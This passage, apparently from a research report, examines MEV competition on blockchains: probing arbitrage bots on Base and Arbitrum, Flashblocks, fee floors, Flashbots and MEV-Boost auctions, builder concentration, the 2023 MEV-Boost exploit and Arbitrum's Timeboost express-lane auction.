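| Wang and colleagues | Base and Arbitrum, 2025 | Gas used by all transactions sent to contracts that mostly probed that month | About 25% |
| Pahari and colleagues | Base, September 2023 to July 2025 | Number of transactions that changed nothing except by paying a fee | 37% |

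For Base, much of the gap comes from the different periods covered. Wang and colleagues' estimate of about a quarter, published through the blockchain company Category Labs, covers all of 2025. In their daily figures, probing used more than 50% of gas in early 2025 and then declined. For Arbitrum, the choice of which contracts to count probably matters more. Solmaz and colleagues counted only contracts that had completed an arbitrage, whereas Wang and colleagues also included contracts that search for loans to liquidate.

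The 37% is a share of transactions, not gas, and includes users' failed trades and some phishing. Pahari and colleagues attributed 68% of these transactions to speculative searching, or about a quarter of all transactions on Base.

Flashbots found similar levels of probing on other rollups that use the OP Stack, the software behind Base and Optimism. On Optimism, probes used about 57% of the gas but accounted for only about 9% of the fees. Flashbots also reported that bots used 40% of the space on Solana, although its own measurements covered only OP Stack chains.

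Base greatly increased its capacity after March 2024, when Ethereum's Dencun upgrade made it much cheaper for rollups to record their data. Wang and colleagues found that by June 2025, probing bots' gas use on Base had grown 184-fold, while everyone else's had grown about 11-fold. According to Flashbots, probes used almost all of the 11 million gas per second of capacity that Base added between November 2024 and February 2025. Etherscan, a service for looking up blockchain data, announced that it would end free automated access to its Base data because of the cost of handling so many transactions.

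Flashbots concluded that MEV had become the main limit on the growth of blockchains. That is probably too strong, since its own data show ordinary use of Base growing again after February 2025. In Wang and colleagues' model, the probes' share also levels off if user demand and capacity grow together. Flashbots had an interest in the question because it was designing an auction to replace probing.

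### Three designs of arbitrage bot

In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz (2026) asked which bots were responsible for the failures. They collected 21.4 million successful arbitrages on Base between June 2025 and February 2026, and 986 million failed attempts by the same 4,365 bots. About 950 million of the failures were probes that ended without reverting, and the other 36 million were reverts.

A failed transaction often doesn't reveal which trade the bot had in mind, so Wu and Öz studied the successful ones. Each week they sampled up to 50 arbitrages per bot, about 360,000 in total, and compared the pools that each transaction read with the pools where it traded. They identified three designs:

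- **Fixed-route bots** find an opportunity on their own computers, then send a transaction that goes straight to the trades. The typical transaction reads no prices first.
- **Route-checking bots** also choose a route in advance, but the transaction checks prices along that route before trading.
- **Scanning bots** leave the search to the transaction, which reads prices in more pools than it will use and then picks a route. The typical successful transaction makes 40 reads before it trades.

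| Design | Successes | Failures | Failures per success | Average gas cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-route | 7.67 million | 23.6 million | 3 | 0.000095 ETH |
| Route-checking | 8.83 million | 27.6 million | 3 | 0.000045 ETH |
| Scanning | 4.87 million | 934.3 million | 192 | 0.000253 ETH |

Scanning bots made 23% of the successful arbitrages but about 95% of the failed attempts. In most weeks, 30 to 50 of these bots together sent roughly 20 million failed transactions. These failed transactions used 19.6% of all gas on Base, whereas successful arbitrages by all three designs used only 1.3%.

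To classify the bots, Wu and Öz assumed that a bot's failures in a given week came from the same design as its successes, but they could not check this transaction by transaction. Some bots classified as route-checking may actually have been scanning a small set of pools that happened to match the ones where they traded. The classification also leaves out bots that never succeeded. But scanning bots had about 60 times as many failures per success as the others, so modest classification errors would not change the main result.

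Scanning remains attractive despite its cost because it can find routes that a bot's owner has not yet mapped. After the tokens AVNT and MIRROR launched in September 2025, the number of active scanning bots rose to 220 in one week, from the 30 to 50 usual in August. Over four weeks, 504 scanning bots made 147 million failed attempts. Of these bots, 464 appeared only during that period. Bots of other designs later took over most of the trade in the two tokens, presumably because the new routes had become familiar.

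### Flashblocks: fewer scanners, as many failures

Base switched to 200-millisecond auctions, known as Flashblocks, on 7 July 2025. The early slices of each block have limited room, so a scanning transaction that uses a lot of gas may have to wait while one that uses less takes the profit.

Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after it, leaving out the week of the launch.

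| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning bots as a share of active bots | 63.1% | 25.1% |
| Number of scanning bots | 782 | 157 |
| Failures by scanning bots | 68.4 million | 70.5 million |
| Failures per scanning bot per week | 72,490 | 314,710 |
| Failures by all three designs | 75.8 million | 74.8 million |
| Average success rate of fixed-route bots | 35.8% | 43.6% |

Most of the scanning bots disappeared. Those that left had searched the most, typically reading 57 prices before a successful trade. The 37 that stayed cut their typical number of reads from 39 to 12. But they and some new bots probed so much more often that the total number of failures hardly changed.

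In Wang and colleagues' formula, the number of probes depends on the size of the prize and the cost of an attempt, not on how many bots send them. Flashblocks made heavy attempts less likely to win but did not raise the price of an attempt, which may be why a few bots with lighter transactions could replace the hundreds that left.

Flashblocks may have reduced the gas used by failed scans, though not immediately. Before Flashblocks, failed scans used between a third and nearly half of Base's gas each week. They still used about 31% on average over the next four weeks, then fell to 16% in the week of 10 August. Much of that drop came from four very active bots that stopped or cut back, so it is hard to say how much of it Flashblocks caused.

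Two other changes complicate the comparison. Wu and Öz acknowledge that scanning bots were already leaving, probably because a boom in tokens linked to AI agents was ending. The number active each week fell from 309 in mid-June to 125 just before the launch. On 18 June, Base had also cut its target for the amount of gas in a block. Wang and colleagues found that in the 30 days after that cut, gas used by probing bots fell by 34% and other gas use fell by 24%.

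Wu and Öz's shorter comparison, which begins on 22 June, avoids part of this problem. Scanning bots still fell from 61% to 28% of active bots, while the average number of successful arbitrages per week rose slightly. This makes it more likely that Flashblocks caused many scanning bots to leave. The effect of Flashblocks on failures overall is less clear. Anchuri and colleagues found that the share of Base transactions that reverted rose from 7.8% in June to 11.4% in August, but could not determine whether Flashblocks was the cause.

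### Fee floors: a price on every attempt

Base next made each attempt more expensive by introducing a minimum base fee in December 2025. It raised the minimum four times by late February 2026, to 25 times its starting level. The table lists the changes in daily gas use that Wang and colleagues measured around each step, and the market events that Wu and Öz identified as complications.

| Date of step | New floor (gwei) | Gas used by probing bots | Other gas | Complication |
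|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December | 0.0002 | −40% | +9% | |
| 18 December | 0.0005 | −55% | +19% | Trading slump in late December |
| 22 January | 0.001 | +104% | −6% | Burst of new meme coins |
| 2 February | 0.002 | +48% | −6% | Burst peaks and fades |
| 19 February | 0.005 | −20% | −3% | |

Probing bots' share of Base's gas fell from 27% to about 10% over the whole period, and it mostly stayed below 10% from March to June 2026. The two increases during that period show that a large enough prize can outweigh a higher fee, as the break-even condition predicts.

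The fee floor removed searches that seldom found much, whereas Flashblocks had mainly removed heavy ones. Wu and Öz found that scanning bots fell from 22% to 8% of active bots, but the remaining scanners did not read fewer prices per transaction. Bots that made many attempts for small wins tended to disappear, while some that probed heavily survived because their wins were large. Around the first and last steps in the fee floor, which had the fewest complications, the surviving scanners more than doubled the value they traded per attempt.

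Arbitrum doubled its own minimum gas price to 0.02 gwei in January 2026, with less effect. Wang and colleagues compared the 90 days before and after the change and found that probing bots' gas use fell by 23% and other gas use by 16%, so the bots' share declined only from 21.5% to 20%. In February, three short-lived contracts used 45% of all probing gas on Arbitrum, temporarily reversing the decline.

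Bots still have a reason to race when there is a fee floor. In Wang and colleagues' model, they still spend about as much in total as the prize is worth, but on fewer probes. Base's final floor of 0.005 gwei was close to the median price that arbitrage bots paid in early 2025, when they were using half of Base's gas, so the same floor might do much less to limit probing in another trading boom.

After Wu and Öz summarized their study on a Flashbots forum, one reader argued that Base should charge more. The reader said that scanning bots use Base as a cheap computer, and that Base was selling the computation for less than it cost. The reader calculated that even if the minimum fee rose tenfold, a simple payment in the dollar-linked token USDC would cost about 0.4 cents. Wu and Öz agreed that such an increase would eliminate scanning, and with it about 95% of the failures. But they warned that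 some searchers might switch to fixed routes, and that more fixed-route attempts would then fail because only one bot can win each opportunity.

### What revert protection can and cannot stop

Unichain, a rollup from the company behind the exchange Uniswap, has another remedy. Its block-building software, Rollup-Boost, runs transactions before including them and leaves out any that would revert. This helps a fixed-route bot that arrives too late, because its failed transaction takes up no space in the block.

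A probe that reads prices and finds no profit ends normally instead of reverting, so revert protection lets it through. On Base, reverts made up about 71% of fixed-route bots' failures but less than 1% of scanning bots' failures. Stopping every revert in Wu and Öz's data would have removed less than 4% of all failed attempts. A fixed-route bot can also avoid the filter by checking prices first and ending without a revert if the profit is gone. Wu and Öz observed that on Unichain, revert protection helped with reverts but did not reduce probing.

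A stricter filter could leave out every transaction that changes nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that this would save work for the rest of the network, but the block's producer would still have to run each transaction to see whether it changed anything. If failures were also free, bots would have little reason to limit their attempts, and the producer might need to cap the number from each sender.

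Monad instead charges for all the gas a sender reserves, whether or not the transaction uses it. Probes tend to reserve enough gas for a full trade but use only part of it when there is no profitable trade, so this rule mainly raises the fees on unsuccessful probes.

### Deciding while the transaction runs

A probing bot sends its transaction and accepts the fee before it knows whether there is anything to gain, but it commits only to a rule, such as trading if the prices in certain pools allow a profit and otherwise stopping. The transaction applies this rule when it runs, using exact and current prices. Probing therefore only superficially resembles what Kokotajlo feared, which was agents committing before they think. A probe is a conditional commitment that cancels itself for a small fee, much like the transaction in the division of 100 that demands 70 only if no other demand is on record.

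The hurry therefore does not usually lead bots into bad trades, because they check for a profit within the transaction itself. But they repeat this check hundreds of times, and every computer on the network must run each one too. Flashbots estimated that probing bots used 56% of Base's gas in February 2025 but paid only 14% of its fees.

Competition did not eliminate bots that planned before sending transactions. Fixed-route and route-checking bots together made 77% of the successful arbitrages in Wu and Öz's data. Fixed-route bots also succeeded more often after Flashblocks, which Wu and Öz think may be because more frequent updates gave them more current information. A faster race can therefore favour planning if it brings fresher information as well as shorter deadlines.

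Agents in a commitment race may not be able to use the same method. A probe can check everything it needs on the chain, and nothing can change between the check and the trade. But a rival's private commitments may leave no record to check. A commitment would also be of little use as a threat if it cancelled itself whenever keeping it would harm the agent.

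## Did private sealed-bid auctions end the bidding wars on Ethereum?

Private auctions largely ended the public bidding wars on Ethereum's main network. By early 2022, only about one sandwich attack in 18 went through the public mempool. But the bots kept competing in private, bidding so high that miners took most of their profits. After September 2022, the builders who assemble blocks fought a faster bidding war of their own.

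### How the Flashbots auction worked

Flashbots published its design in November 2020 and opened the service in January 2021. The auction had four steps:

1. A searcher finds an opportunity and puts the necessary transactions into a bundle, an ordered list that a miner must execute in full or leave out. A bundle can include a stranger's transaction copied from the public mempool, so a sandwich attacker can fix its own two trades around the victim's.
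2. The searcher attaches a payment for the miner and sends the bundle to a relay, a server that Flashbots ran to protect miners from floods of junk. Other searchers can't see the bundle or the payment.
3. The relay forwards the bundles to the miners who have joined the system.
4. The miner puts the bundles that pay best into the next block and ignores the rest.

A losing bundle never reaches the chain, so the loser pays no fee. Under these rules, the loser of the Free Coin auction would have paid nothing and used no block space. Flashbots strengthened this protection in April 2021 with software that discarded any bundle containing a transaction that would revert.

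Searchers who won an auction could still lose money. Weintraub, Torres and colleagues (2022), in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*, found that 7,666 of the 485,680 sandwich attacks sent through Flashbots were unprofitable, losing about 114 ETH in total, because the searchers had written faulty contracts.

The auction also hid bids only from rival searchers. Miners could read every bundle, and nothing in Ethereum's protocol stopped them from copying the trades for themselves. Flashbots relied on screening miners before they joined and permanently banning any that altered or stole a bundle. Weintraub and colleagues thought the threat of a ban was enough, because the profit left to steal was small compared with the income a banned miner would lose.

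Miners joined Flashbots quickly. Those who mined at least one Flashbots block in March 2021 controlled 61.7% of Ethereum's computing power that month. The share was 97.6% for May and about 99.9% by February 2022.

### How far did public bidding stop?

To find out how attackers were sending their transactions, Weintraub and colleagues recorded about 126 million pending transactions from the public mempool. They classed a transaction as private if it appeared on the chain but not in these records. The table gives their results for sandwich attacks between late November 2021 and late March 2022.

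| Route | Sandwich attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | 81,089 | 81.1% |
| Other private channels | 13,238 | 13.2% |
| Public mempool | 5,601 | 5.6% |

The method could have counted some public transactions as private because the researchers' computer missed them, but that is unlikely to explain such a large majority. Sandwich attackers had also used open bidding heavily. The evidence for arbitrage is less complete. Weintraub and colleagues found that 26% of arbitrages between May 2020 and March 2022 used Flashbots, but that period includes nine months before the first Flashbots block, and they did not work out how many of the other arbitrages were private.

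The fee reform of August 2021, which introduced the base fee, can't have caused this move, because nearly all the mining power had joined Flashbots by May. The reform still let senders outbid each other through the priority fee, so it did not remove the reason for a bidding war. It did make winning slightly more expensive, because searchers would have to pay the base fee on every transaction that entered a block, as Flashbots warned them that summer.

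### Did the auction make transactions cheaper?

The effect on other users' fees is much harder to isolate. Gas prices fell sharply in early April 2021, and Flashbots noted that many people on Twitter were discussing whether its auction was responsible. Weintraub and colleagues thought it was, and suggested that the auction had split the queue in two, so that ordinary users no longer had to outbid arbitrage bots. Prices fell before the two nearest protocol upgrades that year, and rose again from September, when Flashbots activity declined.

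This is a correlation in a single price series, and other things were changing. Miners raised the block gas limit from 12.5 million to 15 million later in April, which can't explain the first fall but may have helped keep prices down. The August reform doubled the maximum block size, but it adjusted the base fee to keep average use near the old limit, so it added little lasting capacity. Demand from ordinary traders also rose and fell throughout the year.

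Theoretical work also gives reasons for doubt. Qin and colleagues concluded that Flashbots would not reduce congestion. In their 2022 study, Capponi and colleagues predicted that the lowest fee needed to enter a block would rise, partly because a private channel would attract users who had stayed away for fear of frontrunning. However, a later version of their model assumes that a failed bid costs nothing, so it leaves out one of the savings the auction was meant to bring. The auction probably lowered fees in the spring of 2021, but these studies do not show by how much.

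### Miners took the searchers' profits

The gain to miners is clearer. Weintraub and colleagues compared average profits from sandwich attacks sent through Flashbots with those from other attacks.

| | Without Flashbots | With Flashbots |
|---|---|---|
| Miner's average profit | 0.048 ETH | 0.125 ETH |
| Searcher's average profit | 0.13 ETH | 0.02 ETH |

If these averages describe the two sides of the same attacks, the miners' share rose from about 27% to about 86%. In the libmev data for 2024–25, searchers paid a similar share of sandwich revenue in tips, 87%, so the change seems to have lasted.

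The comparison isn't controlled, because the attacks outside Flashbots may have involved different opportunities. It also overstates what searchers used to earn, since the researchers subtracted the fees for successful attacks but not those for failed attempts. But Capponi and colleagues found the same pattern with different data. They estimated that joining the private channel brought miners about 0.16 ETH, or $500, more per block, and that arbitrageurs' costs rose by about a third relative to their revenue. In the 2025 version of their paper, they report that attackers' cost-to-revenue ratios in private pools had converged to one, meaning that fees took almost all of the attackers' revenue.

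*Do Private Transaction Pools Mitigate Frontrunning Risk?*, by Capponi, Jia and Wang, explains why with a model in which two bots see the same opportunity, worth c. In the public pool, one bot opens just above the lowest fee that will get its transaction into the block, and the other may get a chance to raise the bid by the minimum before the auction ends. The winner therefore pays little, as in the Free Coin auction. In the private auction, each bot bids once, without seeing its rival's bid. If one bot planned to bid less than c, the other could win by bidding slightly more, so both bid c.

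A miner outside the private pool cannot see the private bids, so the bots send their transactions to both pools. If a share α of miners has joined and the winning public bid is b, the miners' average income from the opportunity is

αc + (1 − α)b

With a prize of 1 ETH, a public bid of 0.02 ETH and a joining rate of 60%, miners collect about 0.61 ETH on average, up from 0.02 ETH before the private pool existed.

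This result depends on both bots being certain they have a rival and agreeing on what the prize is worth. When they are less certain, they can keep more of the prize, as searchers did with ordinary arbitrage in 2024–25. But the direction of the change was predictable, because Flashbots' own documentation lists maximizing validators' payoffs as a property of the auction.

For society, this was still an improvement on the open auctions, because payments to miners replaced some of the waste from failed transactions.

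### Were ordinary users better off?

Users could also hide their own trades from sandwich bots by sending them privately. Capponi and colleagues cite a finding that attackers frontran only 8 of more than two million private transactions.

The drawback was that a private transaction could enter only the blocks of miners who had joined. Suppose a trade is worth v to the user, and that in the public pool a bot would take c from them with probability p. Ignoring fees, the user expects v − pc from the public pool and αv from the private one, so the private pool is better if

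α > 1 − pc/v

If v is 10 and p is one half, a user who stands to lose 2 should use the private pool once more than 90% of miners have joined, and one who stands to lose 8 should use it once more than 60% have. The formula slightly overstates the risk of using the private pool, because a transaction that misses one block may still enter the next. Real users behaved roughly as the formula predicts. A 1% increase in the probability of being frontrun was associated with a 0.6% increase in the proportion of vulnerable transactions sent privately.

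Capponi and colleagues also predicted that some miners would stay out of the private pool to keep users in the public one, where bots would pay miners for the chance to attack them. They supported this with an estimate that only about 60% of miners had joined by July 2021. However, Weintraub and colleagues found that miners with almost all the mining power had joined by then, and that 60.6% of that month's blocks contained a Flashbots bundle. The two studies probably measured different things. A miner who had joined might produce a block without a bundle because no searcher had sent a good one, so the evidence that miners held back is weak.

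Users who stayed in the public mempool were worse off. Bundles made sandwich attacks safer for attackers, and Weintraub and colleagues concluded that Flashbots had increased the total number of MEV transactions. They also cite critics in the field: Juels and co-authors called such services "theft", and Felten called them "a poorly designed tax on users". Flashbots' defence was that the extraction would happen anyway, so it was better to make it open to all and less harmful. That is a fair point about the waste from public bidding, but victims of sandwich attacks gained little from Flashbots unless they also changed how they sent their trades.

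### MEV-Boost: selling the whole block

The first Flashbots auction depended on knowing the miners. No more than 55 of them produced Flashbots blocks in any month, and two produced over 90% of those blocks. When Ethereum replaced mining in September 2022, anyone with 32 ETH could become a validator, and screening them all was no longer practical. The replacement, MEV-Boost, therefore keeps the contents of a block hidden from the proposer until the proposer has agreed to publish it:

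1. Searchers send bundles with sealed bids to builders, and users can send them private transactions.
2. Each builder assembles a complete block and offers the proposer a payment for choosing it.
3. A relay, which both sides have to trust, checks that the block is valid and makes the promised payment. It shows the proposer only the bid and the header, a short cryptographic summary that does not reveal the transactions.
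4. The proposer signs the header with the best bid.
5. The relay releases the full block.

Signing a block commits the proposer to it, because a proposer who signs two different blocks for the same slot can lose part of its deposit. The proposer therefore can't normally read the first block and then publish a version with its own trades.

The system spread almost as widely as its predecessor. According to *SoK: Current State of Ethereum's Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation* (2025), more than 90% of validators use it regularly. A small validator can now sell its turn to propose a block for about as much as a large one can, without knowing anything about arbitrage.

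### The bidding war among builders

MEV-Boost contains two auctions. As the Flashbots forum post *Refund rule* explains, searchers compete in a sealed-bid auction for places in a builder's block, and the builders then compete with each other in a nearly open one. Builders can see the leading bid and respond to it until the proposer chooses.

As in the bidding wars of 2018, the bids in this auction are visible and keep rising, and nobody knows exactly when bidding will close. The main difference is that losing builders pay the proposer nothing and their bids are not recorded on the chain, so the contest does not fill blocks with failed transactions.

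Bidding among builders is also much faster. According to Flashbots' *The Block Auction Arms Race* (2025), the median time a competitive bid stayed in the lead fell from 84 milliseconds to 20 over 18 months. This gives builders a reason to pay for faster software and for servers close to the relays. As in other speed races, much of this spending is probably wasted.

Speed gives builders an advantage over searchers too. A searcher has to submit a sealed bid before the block auction ends, while a builder can keep revising its offer as prices move. *Refund rule* reports that several searchers have used a builder's position to get ahead of their competitors. A searcher that runs its own builder can avoid the sealed auction.

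### Exclusive order flow

A few builders usually win this contest. Mizrach and Yoshida found that the top three built 85.9% of blocks between January 2024 and April 2025. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms would score 1,000, and three would score about 3,333. Validators scored 1,009 in the month after mining ended. The builders' score was about three times that, and 2.5 times the miners' score before then.

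Many researchers attribute this concentration to exclusive order flow, transactions that a user, an application or a searcher sends to only one builder. Suppose two builders can each fill a block with transactions worth 1 ETH, and one of them also has an exclusive transaction that pays 0.5 ETH. Its rival would lose money by bidding more than 1 ETH, so the builder with the exclusive transaction can win by bidding just above that and keep nearly 0.5 ETH. If the sender had given the transaction to both builders, they would have bid each other up to 1.5 ETH, and the proposer would have received all of it.

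The sender and the builder can share what the proposer would have received. *An Observation on Ethereum's Blockspace Market* estimates that exclusive transactions may account for up to 84% of the fees in winning blocks, and that builders refund part of the fees they keep. *Boost+* (2026) summarizes other research that also finds that exclusive transactions reduce proposers' profits. Some of the money that sealed bids had moved from searchers to validators may therefore be moving back towards whoever controls valuable transactions. Builders probably don't keep much of it, since the largest ones have thin profit margins.

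New builders struggle to get order flow because a transaction sent to only one builder has to wait until that builder wins a block. The wait averages ten blocks, or two minutes, for a builder with a 10% chance of winning each block, and 24 seconds for one with a 50% chance. Senders therefore prefer builders that already win often, and *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

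A builder can enter the market by paying proposers more than its blocks earn to build market share. Such subsidies can let it win an auction with a less valuable block. *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (2024) found that about 79% of MEV-Boost auctions were efficient, and that subsidies caused more than half of the inefficient ones.

By December 2025, BuilderNet, a network in which several operators build blocks together, had taken over the share of Beaverbuild, previously one of the largest builders. But the most recent figures, reported in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, suggest that the market remained as concentrated as before. How much this matters depends partly on how BuilderNet's operators behave, because an index that treats them as one firm gives the same result for a shared system as for a single owner.

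### When it pays to commit last

Builders gain by reacting quickly, but a proposer can earn more by publishing its block late. Each proposer has the sole right to a 12-second slot and is supposed to publish at the start. If it delays, more transactions arrive and prices on other exchanges move further, so builders can offer more. The delay has to be short, because other validators vote about four seconds into the slot on whether they have seen a block. A block that arrives too late may get too few votes and drop out of the chain.

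Suppose the best bid starts at 0.050 ETH and rises by 0.005 ETH a second:

| Seconds waited | Best bid (ETH) | Chance that the block survives | Expected payment (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 100% | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.055 | 100% | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 99% | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 80% | 0.052 |

The proposer should wait about two seconds, or slightly less if it accounts for the ordinary reward it would also lose with the block. Waiting like this is called a proposer timing game. Relays can play it for a proposer by delaying their response while higher bids come in, and Flashbots links the builders' latency race to this growing sophistication among relays.

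A fast connection lets the proposer commit later, because its block needs less time to reach the voters. Fast builders use their speed to bid at the last moment with the latest prices. Agents therefore do not always use speed to commit first. Committing early helps when it changes what others will do, as when a driver in Chicken throws out the steering wheel. A proposer who signs early does not influence others in this way and only shuts out better bids. The proposer also does not have to fear that a rival will commit first, since nobody else can propose a block in that slot.

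The race to be late also causes harm, because delayed blocks leave less time for voting and are more likely to drop out of the chain. Proposers who publish on time earn less than those who wait, so they are under pressure to wait too. Competition can therefore push automated agents to decide too late for the good of the group, as well as too early, which was Kokotajlo's worry.

### A signature that did not bind

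In April 2023, someone used a flaw in MEV-Boost to take about $25 million from sandwich bots. Sun and colleagues cited this incident as a failure of a commitment device, with a smaller estimate of the loss. US prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, in May 2024.

The prosecutors alleged that the brothers spent months preparing a bait-and-switch. They ran validators, so they were sometimes chosen to propose a block. They placed trades designed to attract sandwich bots, and the bots responded with bundles that would buy tokens ahead of those trades and sell them afterwards. When the brothers' turn came, they sent the relay a signature for a block that the network would not accept. The relay treated the signature as binding and revealed the block's contents. The brothers then published a different block, in which the bots bought the tokens but could not sell them at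 a profit.

The bots had relied on bundles being all-or-nothing, but that guarantee came from the relay and the builder, and Ethereum did not enforce it. Once the bundle was revealed, each transaction in it was valid alone, and a proposer could rearrange them. The possible loss of a deposit was also a weak deterrent, because the full 32 ETH was worth about $60,000 at the time, a tiny fraction of what the proposer could gain from the block. Relay operators later changed their software so that a relay publishes the block before returning its contents to the proposer. This fixed the flaw, but users still have to trust the relay to work as promised.

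A jury failed to agree on a verdict in the brothers' fraud case in late 2025, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she ruled that prosecutors had presented no evidence of a material misrepresentation, and noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. She added that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or moral. The ruling gives searchers a reason to prefer technical guarantees, since the law may not punish someone who exploits a flaw in an informal guarantee.

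### Moving the auction into the protocol

Ethereum's developers plan to provide such a guarantee through EIP-7732, a proposal to build the separation of proposers and builders into the protocol. Builders would put down deposits, and a proposer would include a builder's signed bid in its block. The builder would reveal the transactions only after other validators had time to vote on that block, and a committee of validators would judge whether the transactions arrived on time. The builder would owe the payment even if it failed to deliver them. Neither side would need a relay to hold the block or guarantee the payment.

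This would protect against an attack like the one in 2023, but it would leave most of the competition in place. A builder with exclusive order flow could still outbid its rivals, and fast builders could still make later bids. The parties could also keep using relays outside the protocol if those offered better terms. The gap between bidding and revealing also creates a new opportunity to decide late, because a builder can withhold the transactions and lose only its bid if prices move sharply against it in those seconds.

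The proposal is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which went live on the Sepolia test network on 6 October, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026). A second test, on the Hoodi network, was due on 26 October, but developers postponed it four days beforehand. EconoTimes reports that they rescheduled it for 15 December at a meeting on 26 November.

Glamsterdam also changes the gas charged for some operations, which could break existing contracts. The security firm ChainSecurity reported 200 findings from its review of the upgrade, 24 of which require developers to upgrade or move a contract, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026). As of 30 November 2026, Ethereum's main network had no date for the upgrade, so its block auctions still ran through MEV-Boost.

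## Did selling the right to go first work on Arbitrum?

Selling the right to go first probably reduced duplicate transactions on Arbitrum, and it raised about $7.5 million in a little over a year. But two trading firms bought most of the access, and in February 2026 they largely stopped bidding against each other. Arbitrum switched to an auction based on priority fees in September 2026.

Ethereum's block auctions sell each block just before it takes effect. Arbitrum's system, Timeboost, instead sold a head start over everyone else one minute at a time, before each minute began.

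### Racing by sending copies

Before Timeboost, Arbitrum's sequencer executed transactions in the order it received them. The chain ignored any priority fee a sender attached, according to Arbitrum's *ArbOS 61 Elara*. A bot could improve its chances only by getting a faster connection or by sending the same transaction many times. Network delays vary at random, so the fastest of 20 copies will usually arrive sooner than a single transaction would. The first copy to arrive takes the profit and the others fail.

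Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Does Timeboost Reduce MEV-Related Spam?*, modelled this race. Suppose n traders compete for a prize worth V, and each failed copy costs C. If delays follow an exponential distribution, a trader's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies sent. This makes the race a Tullock contest with copies in place of money, and traders who are all alike each send

k\* = (n − 1)/n² × V/C

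copies. With two traders, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per failed copy, each trader sends 25 copies and expects to keep 25. They would both do better by sending one copy each, which would leave them with 49. But then either could raise its expected profit to about 65 by sending a second copy. Cheaper failures make the problem worse, since halving the cost of a copy doubles the number sent.

Unlike the probing bots on Base, these traders already know there is a profit to take. They send copies of a transaction only because someone else also knows about the profit.

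### How the express lane worked

Timeboost began on 17 April 2025. It divided time into one-minute rounds and auctioned an "express lane" for each. The sequencer executed the winner's transactions as soon as they arrived and held everyone else's for 200 milliseconds. There was no delay in rounds when nobody bought the lane.

The auction was sealed-bid and second-price. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, or a reserve price of 0.001 ETH if there was no other bid. This format should encourage bidders to offer what the lane is worth to them, because their own bid determines whether they win but not how much they pay.

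Suppose a minute in the lane is worth 0.010 ETH to a trader and the best rival bid is 0.006 ETH. The trader pays 0.006 ETH whether it bids 0.007 or 0.010. If it bids 0.005, it misses a profit of 0.004. Bidding 0.015 instead of 0.010 changes the result only when a rival bids in between, and then the trader wins at a loss. So the trader should bid 0.010, whatever it thinks its rivals will do. In a priority gas auction, where winners pay their own bids, it would have to guess its rivals' bids to choose its own.

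Capponi and Zhu added the lane to their model. In this version, the auction's loser can still take the prize, but only if every one of the winner's copies is delayed by at least the length of the head start. The table applies their equations to the example above, with a head start one-tenth as long as the average delay of one copy. The model allows fractions of a copy.

| | No express lane | With express lane |
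|---|---|---|
| Copies sent | 25 by each trader | 13.8 by the auction's winner, 4.8 by the loser |
| Total cost of copies | 50 | 18.6 |
| Paid in the auction | None | 78.0 |
| Each trader's final profit | 25 | 1.7 |

The auction's loser sends few copies because it has little chance of winning the race, and the auction's winner needs fewer than before because it has a head start. Capponi and Zhu proved that, in their model, the lane always reduces the total number of copies and increases the sequencer's income. But the model covers a single prize whose value both traders know, whereas real bidders had to bid for a minute of opportunities that had not yet appeared.

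### Did the lane reduce spam?

The two main studies seem to disagree about Timeboost's effect on spam. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, examined 48.5 million express-lane transactions up to April 2026 and found that 30.49% reverted. They concluded that Timeboost had moved spam from the regular queue to the express lane rather than eliminating it. Capponi and Zhu found that spam had declined.

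The studies disagree partly because they define spam differently. Messias and Ferreira Torres counted transactions that reverted. Capponi and Zhu looked for transactions with the same sender, recipient, amount and instructions within two seconds, and counted every one after the first, whether or not it reverted. If ten bots each send one transaction for the same price gap, there are nine reverts and no duplicates, but if one bot sends ten identical transactions that check a price and stop without reverting, there are nine duplicates and no reverts.

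The studies also made different comparisons. Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with Base, Optimism, Polygon and Avalanche in the two months before and after the launch. Relative to the other chains, duplicates on Arbitrum fell by about 0.70 standard deviations, measured on a logarithmic scale. When they analysed Arbitrum alone and adjusted for trading volume and Ethereum's fees, they found a drop of roughly 44%. Also adjusting for Arbitrum's own fees and ETH's volatility reduced the estimate to about 36% and made it less certain.

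This is useful evidence, but only one chain adopted Timeboost, so anything else that changed on Arbitrum that spring could have affected the result. The daily number of duplicates also ranged from fewer than 3,000 to more than 640,000. The study ended in June 2025, long before the auction's worst problems appeared.

Messias and Ferreira Torres found that reverts across the whole chain fell from 13.83% of all transactions before Timeboost launched to 12.61% afterwards. Reverted express-lane transactions made up 1.38 percentage points of the later figure. The decline is compatible with a modest improvement, but they had no comparison group, so their figures do not establish that Timeboost caused it.

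The 30% failure rate also doesn't show that the lane failed to reduce spam. To show that, we would need to know how often the same traders' transactions failed before they had the lane. In the worked example, the lane cuts the total number of copies by more than 60%, yet about 93% of the auction winner's copies fail.

One result contradicts the model, which predicted that duplicates sent through the express lane would fail less often than those sent through the regular queue. They failed more often, and Capponi and Zhu suggest that the lane's owners may have overestimated their advantage. The model correctly predicted that traders without the lane would fail more often, and their failure rate rose by about 18 percentage points.

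### Who bought the lane?

Anyone could bid, but few did. Messias and Ferreira Torres counted 494,608 auctions, which averaged 2.4 bids each. Three bidders won 99.74% of them: the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute, which together won 77%, and Kairos, a service that resold access to the lane.

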